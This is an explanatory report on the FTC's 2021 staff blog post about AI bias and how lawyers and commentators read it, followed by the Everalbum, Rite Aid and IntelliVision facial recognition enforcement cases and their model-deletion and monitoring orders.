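# Elisa Jillson's 2021 FTC Post on AI Bias: How It Was Read and What Enforcement Followed

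## What the post said and how its first readers took it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the United States. Its commissioners vote on which cases to bring, and its staff often publish informal advice for companies. On 19 April 2021, Elisa Jillson, an FTC staff attorney, published a short post on the agency's business blog titled *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*. She argued that a company that sells or uses a biased algorithm may already be breaking the law, and she named the laws that could apply.

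According to the FTC's *Speaker Bios* (2019), from a privacy hearing two years before the post, Jillson worked in the agency's Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, and before that in its Division of Enforcement and at the law firm Sidley Austin. Her post was staff guidance, which is advice published by agency employees that doesn't bind companies or the Commission. To act against the conduct she described, the FTC would have to bring a case under a statute and either prove it or settle. In *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* (2025), about a later staff post, the law firm Mintz wrote that such a post isn't formal guidance but likely reflects the agency's thinking on enforcement. This is probably the usual view among practitioners.

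### Three laws and seven pieces of advice

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the broadest of the three laws Jillson cited, prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. She wrote that this "would include the sale or use of – for example – racially biased algorithms". The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs how companies collect and use consumer information for credit reporting, but Jillson noted only that it can apply when an algorithm helps to deny someone a job, housing, credit, insurance or another benefit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance.

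Of the three laws, only ECOA is explicitly an anti-discrimination law, and it covers only credit. The warning about bias in advertising, health care and many other areas therefore rested on that one sentence about Section 5. This was a change of emphasis from the FTC's April 2020 post on AI, in which Andrew Smith, then head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, discussed discrimination in terms of equal-opportunity laws such as ECOA and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment.

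Jillson's advice came under seven headings:

1. Start with sound data. If a data set leaves out some populations, improve it, design around the gap, or limit where and how the model runs.
2. Test the algorithm for discriminatory outcomes before using it and periodically afterwards.
3. Let outsiders look, for example through published independent audits or open data and source code.
4. Don't exaggerate what the algorithm can do or how fair it is.
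5. Tell the truth about how you use data. (Her examples were FTC cases against Facebook and against the photo app Everalbum, which had to delete models it had built from users' photos.)
6. Do more good than harm.
7. Hold yourself accountable.

Jillson's post mixes legal requirements with good practice, and the wording shows the difference. She wrote that statements to customers "must be" truthful and that testing is "essential", but on audits and open source code she asked companies only to "think about ways" to embrace transparency. None of the three statutes she cited requires a company to publish an audit of its algorithm.

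### The deception and unfairness tests

A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product. Jillson's example was a developer who promises clients "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from an algorithm whose training data lacked racial or gender diversity. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, the Commission judges a claim aimed at a particular group from the standpoint of a reasonable member of that group, in this case a reasonable employer. An employer would plausibly buy the product because of such a promise, so materiality should be easy to show. The Commission would also have to show that the claim was misleading, for instance because the developer had no evidence for it, but it wouldn't need a theory of discrimination.

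Jillson wrote that, "in the simplest terms," a practice is unfair if it causes more harm than good. The legal test, which she gave a few lines later, is stricter. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. By the FTC's own account, these limits followed a period in the 1970s when the Commission used its unfairness power against whatever it saw as a violation of public policy. That alarmed Congress, which put the test into the statute in 1994.

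Her example for this test was an advertising model that uses race, colour, religion and sex to pick out the consumers most interested in a company's product. The result is digital redlining, in which some groups never see the offer, much as banks once refused loans to neighbourhoods outlined in red on a map. Jillson compared this to the Department of Housing and Urban Development's 2019 case against Facebook over the targeting of housing advertisements. She didn't apply each part of the test to her example, and the answer is less obvious than the example suggests.

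Whether the injury is substantial depends on the product, which Jillson did not specify. A family that never sees an advertisement for a flat or a mortgage may miss a home or pay more for one, but it is hard to call missing an advertisement for running shoes a substantial injury. The FTC would have the stronger argument on avoidability, since people can't respond to an offer they don't know about, though a company could answer that the same flat was on public listings. Jillson granted that well-aimed advertising has benefits, and the harm should be weighed against how much the protected traits add to them. If the model finds nearly as many buyers without race and sex, those traits add very little and the harm outweighs the benefit. If the model becomes much worse without them, the company has an argument. Jillson concluded only that the FTC "can challenge" a model if it does more harm than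 good. The test does not mention race, so a racial harm counts only as far as it is a substantial injury of the required kind.

The phrase "racially biased algorithms" also leaves open whether a company has to intend the bias. US law separates disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination against people because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others, whatever the intent. An advertising model that considers race looks like disparate treatment. But much of the post was about unintended bias. Jillson wrote of "apparently 'neutral' technology" and of a "well-intentioned algorithm", and one of her main examples was an unintentionally biased tool for allocating health care. Fierce Healthcare's *FTC issues warning using biased AI could violate consumer protection laws* reported an estimate that the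 tool's bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

Jillson seems to have had effects in mind at least as much as intentions, but she never used the term "disparate impact". Smith's 2020 post was more explicit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC offers advice on use of artificial intelligence and algorithms* (2020) summarised it as telling companies to keep validating their models to make sure they have no disparate impact on a protected class. The FTC would look at outcomes as well as inputs, including stand-ins for ethnicity such as census tract. That advice concerned the equal-opportunity laws. Whether Section 5 covers disparate impact is a separate question, which Jillson did not answer in her post.

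### What readers disagreed about in April 2021

Many law firms wrote to their clients about the post within days, and some added very little. Hunton restated the seven items as best practices, largely in Jillson's words. Other readers did more than restate the post, and disagreed even about whose statement it was.

On 20 April 2021, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, ran a notice headlined "FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act". EPIC reported that the FTC had "announced" this and that "the Commission warned companies". That overstates the post, which was staff guidance rather than a decision by vote of the commissioners. No court had ruled on the theory either. EPIC also changed "unfair or deceptive" to "unfair and deceptive", although unfairness and deception are separate tests. EPIC knew the difference between advice and a binding rule, since it mentioned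 in the same notice that it had petitioned the FTC a year earlier to write rules for commercial AI. Orrick's *FTC provides AI guidance* (2021) more accurately credited the post to the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought people should read quite a lot into the post, even though it was by one government attorney. He wrote in The Conversation's *FTC warns the AI industry* (2021) that, in his experience, "FTC staff generally don't go rogue". If a staff attorney felt able to write this way, he reasoned, there was probably wider support for it inside the agency.

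The law firms had some evidence for their reading of the post. Wiley, in *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, linked it to Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who had made racial equity through consumer protection one of her priorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Warns of Greater Scrutiny Over Biased AI* pointed to a recent speech in which Slaughter asked FTC staff "to actively investigate biased and discriminatory algorithms". EPIC was wrong about the post's legal standing, but the post did match what Slaughter wanted.

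Readers also differed on whether the FTC had the power that Jillson described. Wiley more or less assumed that it did, writing that the FTC "will use" its authority under the FTC Act against biased algorithms and treating the seven items as a guide to "compliance expectations". K&L Gates' *FTC Issues New Guidance* (2021) went furthest, telling clients that recognising and correcting bias was now "a legal requirement". The firm also clarified part of what Jillson had left vague, explaining that ECOA covers unintentional discrimination too. The FTC could therefore conceivably challenge a lender whose algorithm rejected applicants from zip codes where most residents belonged to one racial minority.

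Davis Wright Tremaine wrote more cautiously that the post suggests the agency "believes" it can use Section 5 against racially biased algorithms. That verb is weak evidence that the firm had doubts, and in the same alert it made clear to clients that the FTC would be watching the market. But "believes" is more accurate, because Jillson had stated a legal position, and her one sentence on the point cited no case in which the FTC had won on it.

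Debevoise's *The Future of AI Regulation (Part 3)* (2021) pointed out, as the other firms mostly did not, that state attorneys general enforce their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and that some of those laws let private people sue. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could therefore base their own cases on a theory of unfairness that the FTC had suggested.

#### The Supreme Court ruling

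Three days after the post, the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The law firm K&L Gates told clients that the ruling "casts doubt over the extent of the FTC's authority to enforce this guidance", but Nixon Peabody, another law firm, thought it "does little to undermine" the FTC's position on biased algorithms.

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to a federal court for an injunction, and for decades most courts had also let it collect restitution and ill-gotten profits there. In *AMG*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the section doesn't authorise this monetary relief. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains how the FTC can still recover money for a first violation of Section 5. The agency must complete an administrative proceeding and obtain a final cease-and-desist order. It must then file a second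 suit in federal court, under Section 19, and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency can still seek injunctions under Section 13(b), and penalties from companies that break an existing order or certain FTC rules.

Nixon Peabody was right about the law, because the Court didn't decide which practices are unfair, and an order to delete a model isn't an order to pay money. Both Nixon Peabody and Debevoise thought the FTC could still pursue deletion, and Debevoise expected that the agency might rely on deletion more. But K&L Gates had a point about leverage. Much of Jillson's post concerned well-meant algorithms that turn out to be biased, and the "dishonest or fraudulent" requirement fits those cases poorly. After *AMG*, a company with such an algorithm had little reason to fear having to pay consumers compensation for a first offence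 under Section 5.

#### How serious the threat was

Calo called the post "a shot across the bow". He wrote that agencies often use informal statements to let an industry know they are watching, but that a threat this direct was relatively rare for the FTC. He contrasted it with the 1990s, when the agency left internet privacy largely to self-regulation and became assertive only after years of lapses. Fierce Healthcare reported that he also wrote on Twitter that such concrete examples, together with repeated references to statutory authority, were "uncommon".

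He had reservations too. The FTC was chronically short of staff, especially technologists, and *AMG* had just made it harder for the agency to recover money. He didn't expect the industry to change overnight, but he would also have been surprised if the post had been the agency's last word on the subject.

The journalist Molly Wood raised a more basic objection with Calo in *Well, AI got quite the talking to this week* (Wood, 2021). She pointed out that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an AI system is biased, and asked how much the threat could mean. Calo replied that the FTC has to prove that the company engaged in an unfair or deceptive practice, not that an algorithm is fair or unfair by any metric. He compared an unsupported claim about AI to an exaggerated claim about a vitamin supplement.

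This answer works well for deception, which is where his example comes from, but less well for unfairness. To show a substantial injury from a biased model, the FTC would have to show who lost what, compared with how a fair model would have treated them, and that again raises the problem of measurement. Wiley described the same problem for companies, which would have to be "creative and forward-thinking" while the National Institute of Standards and Technology was still working out how to measure and test for bias in AI.

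#### "Will" or "may"

The post's best-known line is the last of its seven headings, in which Jillson told companies to hold themselves accountable or "be ready for the FTC to do it for you". This reads as a promise, but in the paragraph underneath she wrote only that "the FTC may do it for you" if a company fails to hold itself accountable. Her example was credit discrimination, the one area where the FTC had a specific anti-discrimination statute to enforce, and she cited the agency's recent case against the car dealer Bronx Honda.

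Some readers made the warning stronger still. The Next Web's *US companies need to hold themselves accountable for racist algorithms* (2021) ended its headline with "or the FTC will do it for them". Nixon Peabody's *FTC signals increased scrutiny of biased artificial intelligence algorithms* (2021), which predates the firm's piece on the ruling, quoted Jillson as writing "the FTC [will] do it for you". The bracketed "will" may replace the "to" in her heading, a grammatical change, or the "may" in her sentence, which would change the meaning.

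| Wording quoted | Readers |
|---|---|
| Heading: "be ready for the FTC to do it for you" | EPIC, K&L Gates, Wood, Nixon Peabody (later alert) |
| Sentence: "the FTC may do it for you" | Calo in The Conversation; Wiley, without the last two words |
| Both | Davis Wright Tremaine, Hunton |
| A version with "will" | The Next Web, Nixon Peabody (21 April) |

The line a reader quoted is a poor guide to how that reader took the post. Calo quoted the milder sentence and still called it a blunt warning. Davis Wright Tremaine quoted the heading as a "clear" message and later the milder sentence as an "unambiguous" one, apparently without noticing that the two differ.

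### Objections to policy by blog post

Wiley, Hunton, K&L Gates and Davis Wright Tremaine didn't object to an agency setting out its view of the law on a blog. *The FTC's Policy Statements, Reports, and Warning Letters* (2022), by a former FTC official at the law firm Kelley Drye, later made the fullest case against the practice, though it concerned other FTC documents. It argues that such statements aren't enforcement and lack the precedential weight of a litigated case, or even the "soft" precedent of a settlement. They let the agency state a principle exactly as it likes, without tying it to the facts of a particular case, and some advance legal theories that courts or new agency leadership may reject.

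*Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), by the think tank TechFreedom, is about a statement that the Commission itself planned to issue. TechFreedom reminded the FTC of a 2019 executive order under which agencies must treat guidance as non-binding and, where appropriate, invite public comment on it.

The Kelley Drye piece also contains most of the reply. Statements of this kind can change what companies do faster than a single settlement can, and they help lawyers predict which theories and remedies the agency will try. A company is presumably better off learning the agency's view before a complaint arrives. That defence holds as long as everyone treats the advice as advice, but in April 2021 K&L Gates called bias correction a legal requirement and referred to "FTC mandates", giving a staff post a force that Jillson had no power to give it. The warning about new leadership also proved apt,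 since the Commission disavowed discrimination claims under Section 5 in August 2026.

### Where the post can be read now

The FTC has almost certainly removed the post from its blog. In March 2025 the agency removed more than 300 posts, as WIRED first reported. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* found that the business blog then had no posts from between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025, a gap that includes the date of Jillson's post, 19 April 2021. Neither Engadget nor Gizmodo's *Trump's FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft* mentions Jillson's post, so its removal is inferred from the dates. Smith's April 2020 post falls outside the gap.

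Gizmodo noted that deleting posts doesn't change the agency's policies or settlements, and that it may breach federal record-keeping laws. In August and September 2025, the FTC deleted more AI posts, these from when Lina Khan chaired the agency, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*.

Jillson's text survives in copies. An FTC page saved in May 2024 contains the full text, and a repost in *Machine Learning Times* was still online in September 2026. Hunton's 2021 alert added little of its own, but it includes all seven headings and much of the advice under them.

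## Everalbum: the order to delete models built from users' photos

Jillson's example of a company that misled people about their data was Everalbum, a San Francisco business with a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC had announced a settlement with the company three months before her post. The case concerned broken privacy promises, and the FTC did not allege bias. But the settlement included model deletion, an order to destroy models or algorithms built with data that was wrongly obtained or used. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement.

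### What the company did with the photos

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, about 12 million people installed Ever, which let them free up space on their devices by storing photos and videos online. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which used face recognition to group each user's photos by the people in them. Users could tag a face with a name, such as "Mom". Everalbum turned face recognition on for all users of the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off.

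In May 2018 the company began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted the feature. Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) noted that all four places had laws on biometric data. Users elsewhere did not get the choice until April 2019. About 300,000 people answered, and roughly a quarter of them turned face recognition off.

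The FTC brought two counts of deception. The first concerned a July 2018 help article in which Everalbum told users that by having face recognition turned on they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use the face data in their photos. This implied that users had a choice, but most had none until April 2019. The second count concerned Everalbum's statements to several customers who asked about deactivating their accounts. It told them that deactivation would permanently delete their photos. Some 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but Everalbum deleted none of their photos until at least October 2019.

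Everalbum also used the photos to train its own face recognition models. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from users' photos in four rounds and combined them with faces from public datasets. Its scripts kept only clear pictures of people who appeared under the same tag a minimum number of times. The tags users had typed for their own albums probably served as free labels, since a face recognition model has to learn that different pictures show the same person.

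| Dataset compiled | Users left out | What happened to the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | Nobody by location | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | Apparent residents of the US or EU | Discarded after testing |
| June 2018 | Apparent residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Sent to a federal institute for accuracy testing |
| August 2019 | Anyone who had not opted in to face recognition | Used in Ever and sold to businesses |

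The business customers bought the technology under the brand name Paravision, for purposes such as security and access control, and never received the users' photos. Ever's privacy policy did not mention training until NBC News contacted the company in April 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Ever AI under fire for using photo app images*.

Neither of the FTC's counts covers the training of the models, as Perkins Coie pointed out at the time. FTC orders often prohibit more than the conduct the agency has charged, which lawyers call "fencing in", but the firm thought it unusual for so much of a remedy to address uncharged conduct.

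The dates in the complaint make the gap look even wider. The help article was misleading from July 2018 to April 2019, and Everalbum compiled none of its four datasets in those months. The scripts also skipped faces from deactivated accounts, so the second count doesn't explain the deletion of the models either. The better argument for misuse of the data is that users had not agreed to the training. Even the people in the last dataset had opted in only to a feature described in the pop-up as making albums of "you and your friends". The FTC could perhaps have charged Everalbum's silence about training as a deceptive omission, but it did not.

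### What the order required

Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* lists three things that the company had to delete:

1. Within 30 days, all photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
2. Within 90 days, the face embeddings of all users who had not expressly consented to them by then. A face embedding is a string of numbers computed from a picture of a face, which software can compare with other such strings to find a match.
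3. Within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information, including face images, from Ever's users.

The company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. It could keep material the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to describe what it kept and delete it once the obligation ended.

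Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who consented in time, but it had to delete any model trained on Ever users' faces, even if those users had consented. The order, which runs for 20 years, also requires the company to give clear notice and get express consent before it again uses biometric data from a consumer product to train face recognition.

The deletion seems to have done the business little damage. The company closed the Ever app in 2020, before the settlement, and if its own account is right, it had already replaced the models it was ordered to destroy. Singer and Goodyear (2021), in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, cite a company representative who said that Paravision's current model used no data from the app. Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision in September 2021, repeated this in its compliance report a year after the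 order. It wrote that it trained its products only on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers required to obtain consent. It also described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world.

### Why deleting the data was not enough

Training on photos adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it recognises faces better, and deleting the photos later does not undo those changes. A company that has to delete only the data can therefore keep selling the product the data improved.

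When a company sells something through deception, the FTC tries to make it give up the profit, which lawyers call disgorgement. Acting Chairwoman Slaughter (2021), in *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*, argued that violators of privacy law should likewise give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits", meaning the algorithms. The comparison is good up to a point, but disgorgement of money is supposed to take only the gain from the wrongdoing, whereas deletion takes the whole model, including what the company's engineers and lawful data contributed.

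In a separate statement on the case, Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the requirement that Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called it "an important course correction" (*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2021). The Commission's 2019 settlements with Google and YouTube over children's data, and with Facebook over issues including face recognition, had let the companies keep the technology. Chopra had dissented from both.

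Chopra was less happy that Everalbum wasn't fined. The FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021), a letter to an advocacy group called the World Privacy Forum, explains that Section 5 doesn't allow civil penalties for a first offence. Chopra thought the Commission could make such penalties possible by turning its settled positions on data deception into a formal rule. He also noted that Everalbum had taken more care with users in the three states that had biometric laws, and he urged Congress not to override such laws.

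Chopra opened by saying that facial recognition "reinforces harmful biases" and ended by calling for action against providers who make false claims of accuracy or engage in "unfair, discriminatory conduct". Nothing in the complaint supports either charge against Everalbum. He was giving his views on the technology in general and on what the FTC should do next.

### The settlement came before the post

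The FTC proposed the Everalbum settlement before Jillson's post appeared and made it final shortly afterwards, so the order of events is easy to get wrong. The agency announced the proposed settlement on 11 January 2021, nine days before President Biden took office, after the commissioners had voted 5-0 to accept it. The Federal Register (2021) published the terms for public comment on 25 January. Jillson's post followed on 19 April and correctly described the order as "proposed". The Commission approved the final order on 6 May, and Orrick's *FTC settles with photo app developer over its facial recognition technology* (2021) dates the announcement to the following day.

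The post therefore can't have caused the settlement, though the case influenced the post. There is also no sign that the post affected the final terms. The FTC issued the order without changes. Its only concession was a promise to publish the company's compliance report, for which it cited the World Privacy Forum's comment and public interest in the deletion requirement.

Slaughter had already mentioned the case alongside bias in her February speech. She cited it first as a template for future remedies and again in a passage on racial equity, shortly after describing the wrongful arrests of Black men because of faulty face matches. Jillson then put the remedy into practical advice for companies. She discussed testing for discrimination and the Everalbum deletion under separate headings, and she never wrote that a company might have to delete a model because it was biased.

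The reasoning behind the Everalbum order doesn't carry over easily to biased models. A company can build a badly biased model from lawfully obtained data, in which case it has no ill-gotten data to give up. The FTC could try to stop the company from using the model, which would prevent further harm, but it would need another reason to demand that the model be destroyed.

Lawyers were divided on how much this mattered for biased models. Nixon Peabody and Debevoise both counted deletion among the tools the FTC kept after the *AMG* ruling. K&L Gates listed the remaining risks to companies as injunctions, bad press and the cost of defending a case. Singer and Goodyear, writing for the law firm Weil six days after the order became final, told companies to find out where their training data came from, but mentioned neither bias nor Jillson's post. The idea that a company could lose its model because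 of bias existed in 2021, but it was hardly the standard reading. The Rite Aid order of December 2023 made it much more concrete.

### Earlier and later deletion orders

The FTC had required the deletion of algorithms before Everalbum, although Perkins Coie called the requirement unprecedented and the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought it was apparently the first of its kind. The FTC's *Final Order* against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, from November 2019, required the firm to destroy data taken from Facebook users through a deceptive app, along with any "algorithms or equations" derived from it. The firm had gone bankrupt and did not contest the case, which may be why so few people remembered the clause. In July 2019 the FTC had already accepted settlements with the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, that required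 the same. Chopra's dissent in the Facebook case bears the same date as those settlements, so the Commission was requiring two individuals to destroy algorithms at the same time as it let Facebook, a much larger company, keep its own.

Everalbum was still a change, because the company was in business and selling face recognition. In March 2022 the FTC extended the remedy to children's privacy law. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected data from children as young as eight through a weight-management app, without proper parental consent. According to the FTC, the companies had to destroy any work product that had used the data illegally, as well as the data itself unless parents later consented. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies this as the first such order under the Children's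 Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the companies also paid $1.5 million, since COPPA allows fines for a first offence.

Two cases against Amazon businesses followed in 2023. Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' private videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. In the case over its voice assistant Alexa, Amazon had kept children's recordings too long and failed to honour deletion requests. It had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data. The order also barred Amazon from training algorithms on that data, a milder remedy than making it destroy models it had already trained.

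### Is deletion fair, and can anyone check it?

The main objection to model deletion is that it can be far out of proportion to the wrong. Under the words "in whole or in part", a company must delete a model built almost entirely from lawful data, just as it must delete one built entirely from stolen photos. Perkins Coie warned that unwinding the use of face data could be an "existential threat" to some companies. The complaint doesn't give the share of Ever users' faces in each dataset, so nobody outside the case can work out how much they contributed to the models' accuracy.

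One reply is that the company is usually responsible for this problem, since it chose to mix the data, and that removing the influence of particular photos from a finished model is very hard. The company can also train a new model on the lawful data. Paravision apparently replaced its models, but that is only one example. Retraining a face recognition model costs much less than retraining a large general-purpose model, where a small amount of tainted data could put an enormous investment at risk. A fairer rule would probably consider how much the data contributed and whether the company knew it was doing wrong, neither of which the Everalbum order takes into account.

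The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, asked whether deletion destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only their "implementation". The order mentions models and algorithms but doesn't transfer or cancel any patents or copyrights, which suggests that deletion destroys only the implementation. The engineers also keep everything they learned while building the models. Deletion therefore doesn't remove all the benefit the company gained from the data, though it may also destroy value that didn't come from the data.

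Verifying deletion is harder, because someone can copy a model's files in minutes and a missing file doesn't prove that no copy exists. The FTC relies mainly on the threat of punishment. A false sworn statement is perjury, and each violation of the final order could cost up to $43,280. The FTC can also demand further sworn reports and records within ten days and interview employees who agree to it. These powers should deter an ordinary company with something to lose, but the agency needs a reason to investigate. The public has much less information. In its published compliance report, Paravision covers all three deletions in a single sentence, stating that it submitted its statements on time and that they confirmed the deletion.

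## Rite Aid and IntelliVision: bias in facial recognition

The Everalbum case was about consent, but two later FTC face recognition cases involved bias. In December 2023 the agency accused Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, of using face recognition on its customers without guarding against false matches. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a software company, of advertising face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias" without the evidence to support that claim. Jillson's post had warned about similar problems, unfair algorithms in Rite Aid's case and exaggerated claims in IntelliVision's.

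### How the watchlist worked

Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 in what the FTC called "hundreds of stores", most of them in and around big cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, most of whom the company suspected of committing or attempting crimes in its stores. Many of the pictures were poor, including stills from security cameras, phone photos and photos of images on a video screen. Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

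Cameras in the stores captured customers' faces, and software from outside vendors compared them with the watchlist. Each comparison produced a confidence score, which was higher when the two pictures seemed more likely to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their work phones with both pictures and an instruction. The alert generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a marginal one.

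The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the person, escort a patient to the pharmacy counter or call 911. Employees often went further than instructed. When the instruction was only to observe or serve the customer, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

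### The false matches

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. The true error rate is therefore unknown, but the locations of the alerts suggest it was high. In those months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. A picture uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. More than 99% of the picture's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

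Employees acted on such alerts by following customers, searching them, accusing them in front of their families and ordering them out. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after the system matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Some of the FTC's figures on race concern where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. People who shopped in Black, Asian and Latino neighbourhoods were therefore more likely to be surveilled, however well the software worked.

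The software also seems to have worked worse for some groups. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in white areas. So were alerts for people on the watchlist with typically female names. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, but the FTC gave no count of false matches by neighbourhood. Its press release stated as fact that the technology was more likely to produce false positives in Black and Asian communities, but this is an inference from the scores, though a reasonable one. The FTC gave no scores for Latino areas, so its claim that Latino customers were especially likely to suffer false matches is apparently based on where the cameras were.

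### What the FTC charged

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to do five things:

1. Consider the risks to customers, including higher rates of misidentification by race or sex. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".
2. Check the technology's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid sought no test results from either vendor, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.
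3. Keep poor pictures off the watchlist. The company had rules on lighting, angle and facial expression, but it regularly broke them.
4. Train and supervise the staff who used the system. The training materials barely mentioned false matches, if at all.
5. Monitor accuracy once the system was running.

In the unfairness count, the FTC combined these failures into one charge, that Rite Aid used face recognition "without taking reasonable steps to address the risks" of harm from false matches. The count doesn't mention race or sex, so the FTC could have brought it even if the software had been equally bad for everyone. The FTC raised unequal error rates earlier in the complaint, as a risk Rite Aid should have looked for and as a reason some customers were more likely to suffer harm.

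The FTC had long argued data-security cases in this way, faulting companies for leaving foreseeable risks unaddressed. Under this approach, the agency does not have to show that a racial disparity is unlawful in itself, which was disputed. Companies also face a lower standard than they would if equal results were required. A retailer that tested its system, found a gap between groups and took reasonable steps to reduce it would have a good defence even if some of the gap remained.

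The injuries were serious, and customers could hardly avoid a system they didn't know about. The FTC gave the last part of the unfairness test only one sentence, which said that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, and it did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. Rite Aid would presumably have contested this at trial, but it settled. Levy's *Rite Aid reaches settlement with FTC over use of facial recognition* quotes a statement in which the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC described the pilot as only the first stage of a wider programme.

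The complaint's other count was about data security, not bias. A 2010 FTC order required Rite Aid to protect personal information and choose vendors that could do the same. The FTC alleged that the company had shared such information with more than 420 service providers since 2017 and had often failed to vet them properly. For example, it had allegedly checked some by phone and kept no supporting documents.

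### The order

Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* bans the company for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or online. Rite Aid had to delete, within 45 days, the photos and videos it had used with the system and any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. It also had to instruct outside companies that had received this material to delete it.

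The Rite Aid order is worded much like the Everalbum order, but Rite Aid may have had to destroy much less. It got its software from vendors, and the FTC did not allege that the vendors had trained it on pictures of Rite Aid's customers. If they had not, they could keep the software and sell it to other shops. The order therefore required Rite Aid to destroy its watchlist, but perhaps no face recognition model. This makes the case weak evidence that a company can lose a model for being biased.

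After the ban, Rite Aid could use face recognition only under a detailed monitoring programme. The programme covered other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, from the start. The company would have to test each system in realistic conditions, on people who had agreed to take part, and measure how error rates varied by race, sex, age and disability. At least once a month it would have to review the watchlist and remove any picture linked to two or more false results, a rule that would have removed the Bronx picture at the first review.

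The order would also require Rite Aid to tell people when it put them on a watchlist or took action against them because of an alert, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevented it. Rite Aid would have to stop using the system if it couldn't promptly remove a risk of substantial harm, including discrimination, from false results.

| Subject | Jillson's advice | Rite Aid order |
|---|---|---|
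| Data | Fill gaps in the data, design around them, or limit where and how the model runs | Review where the training data came from and whether it represents the customers; set quality standards for pictures |
| Testing | Test for discriminatory outcomes before use and periodically afterwards | Test before use and at least every 12 months, and measure differences in error rates between groups |
| Independent scrutiny | Consider independent audits, or opening data and source code to outsiders | None required for biometric systems; outside assessors check data security only |

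The order turns Jillson's general advice on data and testing into specific duties, but it leaves Rite Aid to assess its own biometric systems and report the results to its own board. The order's provision for independent assessors comes from the data-security part of the case.

### A "strong baseline"

All three commissioners then in office voted for the settlement, and one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, wanted other companies to learn from it. IAPP's *Biased AI systems face the music* quotes him calling the order a "strong baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme, and treats its terms as a guide to what the FTC would expect of similar systems. For other companies the terms were only advice, because a consent order binds only the company that signs it. In *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), he complained that the case had received "too little attention".

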